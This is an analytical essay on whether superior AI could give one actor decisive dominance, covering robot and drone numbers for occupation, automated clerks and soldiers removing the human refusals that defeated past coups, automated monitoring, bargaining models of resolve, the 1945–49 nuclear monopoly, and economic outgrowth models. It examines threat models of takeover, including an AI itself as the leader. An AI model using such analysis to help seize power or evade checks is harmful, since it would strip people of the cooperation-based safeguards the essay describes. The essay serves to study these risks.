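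The number of people machines could replace depends on how the 800,000 spend their time. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of them do paperwork, analysis and translation, 35% watch roads, borders and buildings, and 40% search houses, make arrests, guard prisoners and deal with residents face to face. AI copies could take over most of the first group's work, and cameras and drones could take over much of the second group's. Only capable robots could replace the third group, which is 320,000 people.

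### Robots and drones

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots the world makes now and how many it could make by the end of 2030 in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They assumed that demand for robots suddenly becomes enormous at the end of 2027, perhaps because the software has become much better.

| Machine | Made in 2025 | Yearly rate clearly achievable by end of 2030 | More ambitious rate |
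|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

There are already enough drones to watch the population. Suppose the leader wants 50,000 in the air at all times, one for every 800 inhabitants. If a small drone flies for half an hour and then recharges for an hour and a half, each one in the air requires four in total, or 200,000 drones altogether. That is a little over 1% of a year's output. Crashes and attacks would raise the number considerably, but it would still not be hard to supply.

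Drones can't do much of the rest. A drone can follow a man home or kill him, but it can't arrest him or search his home. A leader with many drones and few police would therefore be tempted to kill people whom police would have detained, which could drive the survivors towards its rivals.

Humanoids are the obvious candidates for arrests and searches, but they are far from ready. Denain and Rivière write that most of today's humanoids can do little useful work, and that buyers mostly want them for research or marketing. Epoch AI reviewed what robots can do and found that they were typically three to ten times slower than people and had rarely been shown to handle objects or places they had not trained on. A robot can make up for some of its slowness by working 20 hours a day. It then does about seven hours of human work at a third of human speed, or two hours at a tenth. At those rates, replacing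 320,000 people who each work eight hours a day would take between 380,000 and 1.3 million robots.

However, long hours make up for a robot's slowness only on tasks that can wait, such as moving crates. Robots that replaced soldiers in a confrontation would have to be about as quick as soldiers, because a robot that took ten times as long to open a door would give a suspect time to react.

Better software could arrive suddenly, and every existing robot could receive it the same day. Hardware would take longer. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, factories could build about 500,000 a year. Even 380,000 robots would take most of the world's current capacity for a year, and 1.3 million would take more than two and a half years. At the rates Denain and Rivière think clearly achievable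 by the end of 2030, a year's production would be enough. They assumed ordinary human managers and left out robots that build robots, so a superintelligence might build them faster. New factories would still take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

Money would not be much of an obstacle. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* puts the current cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 and assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, as they did for solar panels. Increasing production from his starting point of 10,000 a year to 1.3 million would take about seven doublings, which would bring the cost down to roughly $21,000 each. At that price, the whole force would cost about $27 billion. A leader who lost robots instead of soldiers would also face less pressure at home to withdraw.

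The robots' total electricity demand looks easy to meet, but distributing the power would be hard. Live in the Future, a small technology site, gives a humanoid's consumption as 400 to 600 watts. If all 1.3 million worked at once, they would draw about 650 megawatts, less than one large nuclear reactor produces. That power would have to reach charging points all over a hostile country, and residents who want the robots gone will know where the substations are and could attack them.

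### Soldiers and clerks who refuse

Hume's sultan needed guards who would obey him, and a modern ruler also needs the clerks who pay them. Either group can refuse. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Ministry officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, workers went on strike, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

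Automation would weaken this check. Chan and colleagues expect that if governments automate their main functions, anyone trying to seize or consolidate power will need less human cooperation. They give this only a sentence, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. An AI running the payroll would have paid Kapp's soldiers if it had been instructed to obey whoever held the chancellor's office. Neither friends in the crowd nor fear of a later trial would have held back a robot outside the parliament in Moscow.

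The number of guards a ruler needs also affects whom he can choose. A ruler who needs 800,000 guards in a country of 40 million has to recruit one person in 50, so he gets ordinary people, many of whom know someone he wants to arrest. If he needs only 80,000, he can pick one in 500, select for loyalty and pay them very well.

Clerks will probably become replaceable well before soldiers do, because AI is much better at desk work than robots are at arrests. For some years a leader might do without officials like those who defeated Kapp but still need soldiers like those who stopped the Moscow coup. This helps a leader taking over his own country, where the soldiers may already obey him, more than one who has to send an army abroad.

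An AI could also refuse. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring government AI systems to follow the law, among other safeguards. If that requirement worked, the payroll AI would have refused Kapp as firmly as the central bank did. A ruler can seldom win over or replace a whole civil service at once, because its thousands of members decide separately. But identical copies of an AI would mostly decide alike, and whoever controls their training could change all of them in an afternoon. The check would then depend on keeping the ruler from controlling the training. If the AI is itself the leader, the only remaining checks are its own goals and whatever people it still needs.

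### The people machines still need

Machine forces would still need people to build, repair and supervise them. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. That is a small workforce for so many robots, but the estimate leaves out the suppliers of gears, motors and chips. Many of those suppliers are in China, so a leader outside China might need the cooperation of a rival's industry, and in wartime might not get it.

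Repairs have to happen where the robots are. No robot police force exists yet, so there is no good figure for how many technicians one would need. If one technician could maintain 20 robots, 1.3 million robots would need 65,000 technicians, working in a country where people may want to kill them.

Supervision could be the hardest to reduce. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that AI produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which describes how much a system gains when only part of it gets faster. If people must still do a share h of the work, a fixed number of people can get at most 1/h times as much done, however fast the machines are. If that share is 10%, the limit is ten times as much, so the occupation would need at least 80,000 people instead of 800,000.

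A leader can lower h by checking less. Raj reports that an automatic monitor examines every action by the agents on Anthropic's platform, and that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which humans see about 50 of the most serious. An occupier could supervise a huge force this way with a few hundred people. But mistakes at a checkpoint are usually harder to reverse than mistakes in software. In Anthropic's data for August, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. If a robot police force made a billion decisions a month and the same share needed blocking, the monitor would have to stop about 21,000 a month, and any it missed could kill someone.

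People would remain necessary for some time, probably in the tens of thousands for a country of this size. They would only partly restore the old check, because a worker who makes gears may never learn where the robots go, whereas soldiers facing a crowd can see what their orders mean. Technicians on the spot would see what the robots were doing. They would also have more bargaining power than the same number of soldiers, because a strike by a few thousand of them could gradually disable the whole force. A sensible leader would therefore train robots to do the repairs first.

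## Resolve: when the weaker side will not give in

A leader with enough machines to guard every village may still face people who would rather suffer than obey. Strong states have won most of their wars against much weaker opponents, so resolve often fails. But the weaker side has sometimes won through resolve against armies it could not have defeated in battle, and a superior AI would not obviously make people less stubborn.

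### Unequal stakes

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of about 15,000 men. Between 1946 and 1954 it failed to hold the same territory with nearly 200,000, and half a million Americans later failed in Vietnam. Andrew Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, attributed such defeats to a difference in what each side stood to lose. The insurgents could not invade France or the United States, so they never threatened the stronger country's survival. Their own country was under occupation, so for them the war was total.

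A government fighting a limited war has to compete for money and soldiers with everything else its citizens want. At the peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up only about a quarter of 1% of the American population, and sending many more was politically impossible. As casualties and taxes rise, people at home ask why they should sacrifice for a war that isn't protecting them, and the quarrel itself becomes another burden. The insurgents have to survive and keep inflicting casualties and expense. In Henry Kissinger's words, "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." When the French lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954, only 3% of their forces in Indochina were involved, but the government could no longer persuade the country to keep fighting.

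The Soviet Union crushed uprisings in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Mack argued that it succeeded because it had a great deal at stake there, won quickly and did not tolerate opposition at home. But he thought a long limited war would divide even a dictatorship, and pointed to the Portuguese elite's disagreements over its wars in Africa. In April 1974, after he had finished the article, Portuguese officers who were tired of those wars overthrew the regime.

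Mack deliberately assumed that insurgents survive by hiding among the population or in the mountains, and asked only how they then win. Superior AI could undermine that assumption. If it found most of the insurgents, they might lose before anyone in the stronger country grew tired of the war. Mack's argument would still apply to opponents the AI failed to find and to people who resist without fighting.

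### Taking and being given

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), distinguished taking what you want from making someone give it to you. A strong enough army can seize a hill, sink a fleet or expel a population, whatever anyone else wants. Making someone give you something depends on his choices, so you have to threaten to hurt him and persuade him that obeying will spare him. Schelling wrote that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." In his example, a police officer arresting a man can knock him out, but to get him to jail without carrying him, the officer uses a painful hold that eases as long as the man walks.

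A threat of this kind needs more than strength. The leader has to know what the target values, and the target has to understand what the leader wants and believe that it will be safe if it complies. A man who expects to die either way has no reason to walk to jail. A leader whose aim is complete domination would struggle to convince the target that it will be safe, and an AI that people suspect of planning to kill them all would struggle more.

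In 416 BC the Athenians told the small island of Melos to join their empire and pay tribute, and pointed out that it had no hope of winning a war against them. The Melians refused. After a siege the Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children into slavery and later sent 500 settlers. The Melians' resolve kept Athens from gaining the tribute-paying ally it had asked for, but it did not save them or stop Athens from taking the island.

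### War as a costly gamble

James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built a simple model that shows when a rational target should give in. Two sides want the same prize, such as a territory. If they fight, the leader wins with probability p and takes all of it. Fighting also costs each side something, whoever wins. Call the prize's worth to the target V and the target's cost of fighting c. If the target fights, it can expect

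(1 − p)V − c

If the weaker side hands over the whole prize, it gets nothing, so it resists a demand for everything when (1 − p)V is greater than c.

Suppose the target values the prize at V = 100 and the harm it would suffer from fighting at c = 4. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning, the target's chance of keeping the prize is worth 5, which is more than the harm from fighting, so it resists. At 99%, that chance is worth only 1, so it yields. The threshold between resisting and yielding is 1 − c/V, which is 96% here. It is higher for a target that values the prize more or suffers less from fighting.

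| Leader's chance of winning | Fighting is worth this much to the target | Most the target will hand over without a fight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 80% | 16 | 84 |
| 95% | 1 | 99 |
| 99% | −3 | 100 |

The last column matters more than the refusal at 95%. A target that won't surrender everything at those odds will still surrender 99 parts out of 100, since that leaves it as well off as fighting would. Fearon showed that, in general, because war harms both sides, there is always some bargain that both prefer to it. If both sides know the odds and how much harm war would do to each, the leader asks for the most the target will accept, and nobody fights. In this model, the optimists are right that enough superiority works.

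The model fits Mack's wars if we add what the leader stands to gain and lose. Let W be the value of the prize to the leader, k its losses from a war, and p its chance of winning. It will carry out a threat to fight only if pW is greater than k. If the prize is worth 10 to the leader and it would lose 12 in a war, the threat is empty even when victory is certain, and a target that knows this can ignore it. The leader would then need to lose less in a war or have a stronger reason to fight, since a greater chance of winning would not help.

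The simple model never produces a war, so Fearon asked what it leaves out. He thought two answers were good, that each side hides what it knows and that neither can bind itself to keep a bargain. He found a third answer, that some prizes can't be divided, less convincing.

### Things people will not trade

In principle, almost anything can be split, with a side payment if necessary, and two claimants to a throne could draw lots. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Princes used to buy and sell land, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, but Fearon observes that nationalism has made such deals much harder. Powell (2006) argues that even a truly indivisible prize doesn't explain a war by itself. Drawing lots would be less destructive than fighting, but the two sides can't rely on it because the loser could go back on the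 deal.

Some people refuse to put a price on what they hold sacred. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that gave up land or something else they might hold sacred. Among those who did hold it sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence. They became less hostile when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

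In Fearon's model such a person has an unlimited V, so (1 − p)V exceeds any cost unless the leader is certain to win. A leader can defeat him but can't make him agree. An AI that understood him well might think of a symbolic concession that would move him and that a clumsier negotiator would miss, but the leader would still have to make it. People also exaggerate their resolve. A government that calls a province sacred may be bargaining, and many people who swear never to submit do submit once soldiers arrive. Denmark's government gave in to Germany within hours in April 1940. It is hard to tell beforehand how many people in a population mean what they say, and a few per cent can be enough for an insurgency.

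### Doubts about the leader's strength

The target acts on the odds it believes. If the leader would win 99 times in 100 but the target thinks the figure is 90, the target expects resisting to bring a gain of 10 and a loss of 4, so it fights a war it will almost certainly lose.

The leader could try to correct the mistake by describing its strength, but a weak leader would make the same boast, so the target has little reason to believe it. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders were nearly certain they would win and made no serious concessions. Japan's chief of staff put the chances at about even, and he knew much more than they did about both armies. Saying that their troops were good would not have convinced the Russians, and explaining how the Japanese planned to win would have helped the Russians stop them.

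Superior AI would make this problem worse in one way, because it is harder to see than a battleship. A leader could shut down the target's power grid for an hour as proof, but the target's engineers would then know which vulnerability to fix. If the leader kept the capability secret instead, it would not frighten the target until it was used. Karl Mueller makes the general point in the Perry World House volume that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whatever it can really do.

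Demonstrations can work. Schelling describes the Hiroshima bomb as aimed politically at the survivors in Tokyo. But on 9 August 1945, with Hiroshima destroyed, the Soviet Union newly at war with Japan and news of Nagasaki coming in, Japan's six most senior leaders still split evenly over surrender terms, and the emperor had to decide. The stronger side might have to do a great deal of harm to convince a doubtful target.

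### Fear of the next demand

Giving in can also lead to greater losses later. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and all three agreed. By the following August it had annexed them. Finland refused similar demands and fought. It lost the war and about a tenth of its territory but remained independent. Fearon uses Finland as an example of a small state that fights a losing war to show that it is hard to subjugate. If only the state itself knows how much a war would hurt it, fighting is one of the few ways to prove that the harm is less than the leader hoped.

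The worry is greater when the leader is getting stronger. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the target over time, of which 10 comes this year and 90 later. Today the leader would win a war half the time. Next year, with better AI, it would win 99% of the time, and the target would then have to give up everything. If the target fights now at a cost of 4, it can expect 50 − 4 = 46. If it waits, the leader can offer it at most this year's full benefit of 10. The leader may promise to be generous next year, but by then it will have no reason to keep the promise and nobody will be able to force it to.

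Fearon stresses that the weaker side in this situation fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an attack. The dominance doctrine predicts almost the same situation, in which a small lead grows until nobody can close it. A target that believes the doctrine has a strong reason to refuse early demands it might otherwise accept, while one that doesn't may make small concessions year after year until it can no longer resist. An optimist could fairly say that a clever leader would hide its progress and keep its early demands modest.

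A leader could also make its promises believable by giving some of its strength away. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by doing this if it avoids a war. The leader might share its AI with the target, but it would then have little advantage left. Or it might build the treaty into the AI and let the target's engineers inspect it, though nobody knows whether engineers could verify this in a system cleverer than they are.

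### Cooperation that victory cannot seize

In Fearon's model, the winner of a war collects the prize. This assumption fits land, ports and oil fields, which are still there when the defenders have gone, much better than it fits Taiwan's chip factories. An invader could capture the buildings, but running the machines takes thousands of experienced engineers and a steady supply of parts and service from firms in other countries. If half of the factories' value depends on people who won't work for the invader, even a certain victory would gain only the other half.

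The invader can threaten the engineers, which is Schelling's painful hold. But it has to keep up the threat, and an engineer can ruin a batch of chips in ways that look like an accident. The invader also has to know what good work looks like to punish bad work. AI could help by comparing each engineer's results with what the process should produce.

AI could help more by making the engineers unnecessary. For each job that copies and robots can do, the leader no longer needs people's cooperation. This may be AI's largest effect on resolve, even though it doesn't involve changing anyone's mind. If machines could run the factories, farms and mines, the inhabitants' refusal to work would do the leader very little harm. Only people can supply some things, such as a vote, a sincere conversion or a treaty that their children will respect, but some leaders will not want any of these.

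### When the leader loses only machines

Most of the burdens that wear down Mack's strong states fall on their own people. Conscripts die, taxes rise, and in the last years of the Vietnam war American soldiers mutinied, deserted and sometimes murdered officers who sent them on dangerous patrols. Mack thought the French turned against the Algerian war more because of what it did to them than because of what it did to the Algerians. A robot has no parents to protest and will not desert. Schelling remarked in passing that a threat of damage doesn't work on a vehicle with nobody in it. The owner may want his vehicle back, but he will risk it for much less than he would risk a son.

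Lower costs also make threats of war more credible. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* argues that persuading others that you would fight abroad at great cost and risk takes more than military capability. Less persuasion is needed when the cost is lower. In the earlier example, a leader who valued the prize at 10 could not credibly threaten a war that cost 12. If machines cut the cost to 3, the leader could.

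Lower costs also weaken the target's hope of outlasting the leader. Kissinger's maxim depends on the strong side getting tired. Suppose an occupier has a 10% chance of giving up and leaving each year. Over twenty years, the chance that it leaves is about 88%, so a patient insurgent has good reason to wait. If machines cut the yearly chance to 1%, the twenty-year chance falls to about 18%.

The American air war in Laos is an early example of war with few soldiers at risk. Mack notes that it created more refugees than the bombing of Vietnam but attracted much less controversy because the government kept the press away. The bombing lasted nine years, but the Communists still took over the country in 1975. The United States could have continued, but bombing alone did not make its enemies stop, whereas robots that could hold ground might have.

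Reducing the leader's cost of war can make war more likely. Fearon showed that when a leader doesn't know how much war would cost the target, and its own costs are not too high, its best demand carries some risk of war. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both sides, the leader has a 70% chance of winning, and it knows only that war would cost the target between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely. If war costs the leader 16, its best demand is 72, and the target refuses 10% of the time. If machines reduce the leader's cost to 4, its best demand is 78, and the target refuses 40% of the time. The leader is better off on average, but it fights four times as often.

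Better intelligence, by contrast, makes war less likely. If the leader's AI could establish that the target's cost lies between 8 and 12, the best demand would still be 78, and the target would always accept. So AI could make wars between strong and weak either more common or rarer, depending on whether it does more to lower the cost of fighting or to improve estimates of the other side's resolve. Resolve can't be counted the way robots can, and a target has every reason to look more stubborn than it is.

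The target may have machines too. If cheap drones reduced its cost of fighting from 4 to 0.5, it would resist a demand for everything even when the leader had a 99% chance of winning, because a 1% chance of keeping the prize is worth 1, more than the cost of fighting. The target would give in only if the leader's chance of winning exceeded 99.5%.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years after July 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it wanted several things from the Soviet Union. Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that American leaders expected the bomb to make Moscow easier to deal with in eastern Europe. Historians dispute much of his book, especially his account of why Truman bombed Japan, but James Byrnes, the secretary of state, seems to have had such hopes. At the London conference in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov,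 asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Byrnes joked that if Molotov didn't stop stalling, he would pull it out and let him have it. The conference ended without an agreement.

| What the United States wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Freer governments in eastern Europe | The Soviet Union allowed a few opposition ministers at first. By 1948 Communists ruled throughout the region. |
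| International control of atomic energy on American terms (1946) | The Soviet Union refused and continued to build its own bomb. |
| Soviet troops out of northern Iran (1946) | They left, after Iran had also promised an oil concession, which its parliament later rejected. |
| An end to the blockade of Berlin (1948–49) | The Soviet Union lifted it after eleven months, during which Western aircraft supplied the city. |
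| No Soviet attack on western Europe | None came. Nobody has shown that Stalin intended one. |

The Soviet Union was fairly careful about taking things the Americans were protecting, and during the Berlin blockade it did not shoot down the supply planes. But it gave up almost nothing important that it already held, and Molotov's joke suggests that it openly refused to be impressed.

David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the bomb made Stalin more cautious about using force, because he did not want a war, but also less willing to compromise, because he thought any sign of fear would bring further American demands. In public, Stalin said that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

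Others explain the result by how weak the monopoly was. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in mid-1948. It had also sent most of its army home, while the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the air force's plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender and might even unite the population behind its government.

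Mack's difference in stakes also applied. The Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people in the war and wanted obedient neighbours between itself and Germany. Most Americans did not think the government of Bulgaria was worth another war, and Stalin could see that. Truman never told him to leave eastern Europe or be bombed, so we don't know how Stalin would have responded.

These explanations have different implications for AI. If Holloway is right, a leader with a frightening new technology could find that its rivals become more stubborn, and superior AI would not obviously prevent that. If the trouble was a shortage of bombs, the case is weak evidence about a leader whose advantage was overwhelming. The American chance of imposing its will was probably nowhere near 99%, so Stalin was right to refuse even in the simple model of the costly gamble. We can't tell from the record how much each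 factor contributed, because they all pushed in the same direction.

Weisiger goes further and doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly in the future would let a state win its everyday disputes, because nuclear powers have so often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. But most of those disputes were too small to justify using the bomb. No state can credibly threaten to destroy a city over a fishing quarrel. Unlike the bomb, a superintelligence would give its owner a range of smaller threats and inducements, and ways to take some things without asking.

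The monopoly was also short, and Stalin knew it might be. His scientists were already working on a bomb with the help of stolen American designs, and they tested one in August 1949, so he had to hold out for four years. A target that expected never to catch up would have much less to gain by waiting.

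## Rival responses: copying, coalitions, sabotage and retaliation

Stalin could refuse American demands partly because he expected to have his own bomb before long. The rivals of a leader in AI would also try to catch up, through research or theft. Those who fell too far behind could still form alliances, sabotage the leader's data centres or threaten nuclear retaliation. They would have much more time to organize if the lead took years, rather than weeks, to become decisive.

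### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose the leader is four months ahead of its closest rival. That lead would hardly matter in an ordinary arms race, but under the dominance doctrine it could be decisive, because AI would do research much faster than people do now. If research runs s times as fast as today, the leader makes 4s months of progress at today's pace in those four months.

In the 1991 Gulf War, American equipment was roughly 20 to 30 years newer than much of Iraq's. Opening a 20-year (240-month) gap in four months of research would require s to be 60, and a 30-year gap would require 90.

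Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, argues that since the Industrial Revolution a 30-year lead has probably been enough for world domination. ("DSA" means decisive strategic advantage, and a "soft takeoff" is an acceleration spread over years.) He had earlier imagined the Germany of 1939 fighting the whole world of 1910. One reader answered that the German tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not supply them. The reader added that the United States had roughly a 30-year lead in weapons over the Taliban in 2001, but the war still ended in political defeat.

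No evidence from 2026 suggests a speed-up anywhere near 60-fold. If AI instantly did the 26% of research and development that it led at Anthropic in August, and the rest went no faster, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1/0.74, or about 1.35-fold. The calculation is crude, since AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead. But for a 60-fold speed-up, the steps still running at today's pace would have to make up less than 1.7% of the work.

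Forecasts of the speedup from fully automated AI research are higher. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, uses an estimate by Eth and Davidson that automation would make AI software improve three to six times faster. At six times, a four-month lead would equal two years of progress at the earlier pace.

Even much faster software progress would not speed up weapons production equally. Weapons need factories, and a four-month lead could end before the first new factory opened. Cyberweapons are the main exception, because they are software and don't need factories.

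### Leaks at human speed

The formula 4s also assumes that the rival stays four months behind while the leader speeds up. Kokotajlo supported this assumption by arguing that secrets would leak at about the pace they do now while the leader's research ran many times faster, because spies would still need years to win promotion and employees would still change jobs at the usual rate. A rival would have a few years, or months, to steal from one well-guarded company, whereas thieves during the Industrial Revolution had decades and a whole economy to target. Even with stolen American designs, the Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb.

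He later realized that his argument was mistaken because he had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 100 discoveries that its rival lacks, and the rival makes 100 a year, the lead is one year. If faster research lets the rival make 1,000 a year, the same 100 discoveries are a lead of about five weeks.

The outcome therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secrets. If both sides keep all their discoveries secret, an otherwise identical rival that starts four months behind stays four months behind, even though the gap in capability grows as both accelerate. If most progress comes from discoveries that both can use, the capability gap barely changes, and the rival's lag shrinks as both speed up.

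| Speed-up of research | Gap if both hoard everything | Gap if nearly all discoveries are shared | Time to close the shared-discovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 year | 4 months | 40 days |
| 6 times | 2 years | 4 months | 20 days |
| 60 times | 20 years | 4 months | 2 days |
| 90 times | 30 years | 4 months | a day and a half |

The two gap columns measure ordinary progress, and a real race would fall somewhere between them. After correcting himself, Kokotajlo thought shared progress works strongly against a decisive advantage, but he still believed one was possible if a single company did about 30% of the important research. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had disputed the original argument, thought a major state could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted a company could.

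Leaks may also happen faster than human speed. A trained AI is a file, and a hacker who copied it would get most of the leader's progress at once, without understanding how the leader made it. But the leader's AI would also be better at guarding the file, so it is hard to say which side gains. A thief would still need computers to run the AI, and with a tenth of the leader's computers, it could run only a tenth as many copies.

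### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might not need to conquer anyone if its economy came to dwarf all the others. Tom Davidson explores this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. When countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. But AI and robots could turn output into more workers, who produce more output, so that larger economies grow faster. His illustration uses the formula

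Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. Under this formula an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world with 40, and they grow at first by 6% and 4% a year. After 15 years the leader has 600 units and the rest have 100. After sixteen and a half years the leader has 6,000 and the rest have 118, or about 2% of the total. The formula reaches infinity a couple of months later, so it has to fail before then, but by that time the leader has already outgrown everyone.

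The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if all the other countries traded among themselves, their combined economy would outgrow it. So Davidson thinks a leader needs more than half of world output to begin with. He thinks this is possible because Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would have about 70% of world output.

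The leader would also have to manage without foreign suppliers, or at least be able to threaten to. No country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson thinks a leader could survive a sudden break in trade even if it cut every country's output to a third, because the leader would keep its share of the total. The leader could lose less by separating its economy gradually.

Davidson finds the objection from diffusion fairly convincing. Others can copy the technology that a leader has to discover. Foreign engineers can take apart a robot they have bought, and a foreign AI developer can train its model on the answers of a model that the leader sells access to. Much of the new production would probably happen abroad anyway, for example when the leader's AI tells German workers how to improve a German factory. To stop this, the leader's government would have to forbid its own companies from making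 some of their most profitable sales. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AIs might do it. So might an American-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

Countries in such a bloc would have a reason to hesitate, because if 51 equal partners out of 100 can leave 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. A shared ideology or a binding agreement might reassure them. A single country faces less of this risk, because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

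A country could also use space to make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead might never be overtaken.

A company would find all this harder. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. To exceed that, a company that monopolized advanced AI and somehow acquired $1 trillion of capital would have to double it nine times, to $512 trillion, before rivals caught up. If they took nine months to catch up, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson estimated that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, though he later thought faster doubling more plausible if AI software had first improved rapidly. He left out the possibility that other countries would respond with force, which they would surely consider if they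 saw a rival double its industry every month.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

Sytsma built a model to find out when a head start grows and when it fades. He calls a lead that keeps growing by itself a decisive economic advantage. In the model, a leader and a follower differ in how good their AI is and how widely they use it. In the simplest case, with x for the gap in quality and z for the gap in use, the gaps change each year at the rates

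x′ = ax + bz
z′ = cx + dz

The number a measures how the gap in quality affects its own growth. It is negative if copying tends to close the gap, and positive if better AI makes it easier to build still better AI. The number d does the same for the gap in use and is always negative in his simulations. The number b measures how much the leader learns by using its AI, and c measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

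Even if a is negative, the gaps widen whenever bc is greater than ad. Suppose copying shrinks both gaps at a rate of 20% a year, so a and d are both −0.2 and ad is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.9, then bc is 0.81 and the lead grows. If b is 0.05 and c is 0.1, bc is only 0.005 and the lead disappears. So a leader can pull away without an AI that improves itself if it learns enough from using its AI.

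The full model adds a gap in computer hardware, which limits how widely each side can use its AI. A chip shortage slows the leader at first, but the leader earns more, so it can buy more chips and learn faster. Sytsma simulated 4,000 contests, each lasting 20 years, with the strength of every effect drawn at random from a wide range.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| The head start fades | 21% |
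| The gap tends to widen but stays below 100-fold | 28% |
| The leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's | 51% |

In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start mostly made large gaps larger. When investment moved quickly, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of 100-fold gaps from 46% to 62%, but the lead still faded in about a fifth of cases. If this is right, a four-month lead could be enough where the feedback is strong, but two years might not be enough where it is weak.

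The 51% figure depends heavily on the range Sytsma assumed for *a*. He drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so AI progress fed on itself in about five out of eight simulations. Roughly 78% of those produced a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5% of the others. He derived the upper limit for *a* by assuming, among other things, that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would survive copying. Davidson was most uncertain about that fraction, so we can't use the model to determine whether diffusion would stop the leader, but it does show how much the result depends on it.

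The simulations also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. Medium-strength restrictions on the leader's access to chips and other supplies prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without self-improving AI but in only 6% of the cases with it. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented the gap in 15% and less than 1% of these cases, respectively. Acting earlier helped, but even strong early measures prevented the gap in only about a quarter of the cases with self-improving AI. A follower a fifth as rich as the leader may be unable to cut off any of the leader's supplies unless it controls one the leader can't replace.

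Sytsma left alliances out of the model and does not claim that a richer country could make other countries obey. The American economy was well over 100 times the size of Afghanistan's throughout the war there.

### Alliances against the leader

Weaker states can sometimes balance a stronger one by combining, but the historical record is only moderately encouraging. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) studied eight international systems over more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. In China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC. The rivals had earlier formed alliances against Qin, but it broke these up with separate deals and bribes.

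Each member of an alliance against the leader wants the others to bear the burden. A country that stops trading with the leader immediately loses access to the leader's best AI, while the benefit of holding the leader back goes to every country, including those that keep trading. The leader can weaken the alliance further by offering cheap AI to the first member to leave. In a very fast race, the allies might still be negotiating when the lead becomes decisive.

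Kokotajlo argued that a large alliance of countries and companies sharing research would leak, so the leader could learn from the alliance while keeping its own discoveries secret. He expected two or three blocs of similar strength rather than the whole world against one. Christiano answered that a leader who sold nothing would have less money for computers and would fall behind rivals who traded with one another. His answer is persuasive over a decade, but a leader backed by a rich government could probably afford to sell nothing for two or three years.

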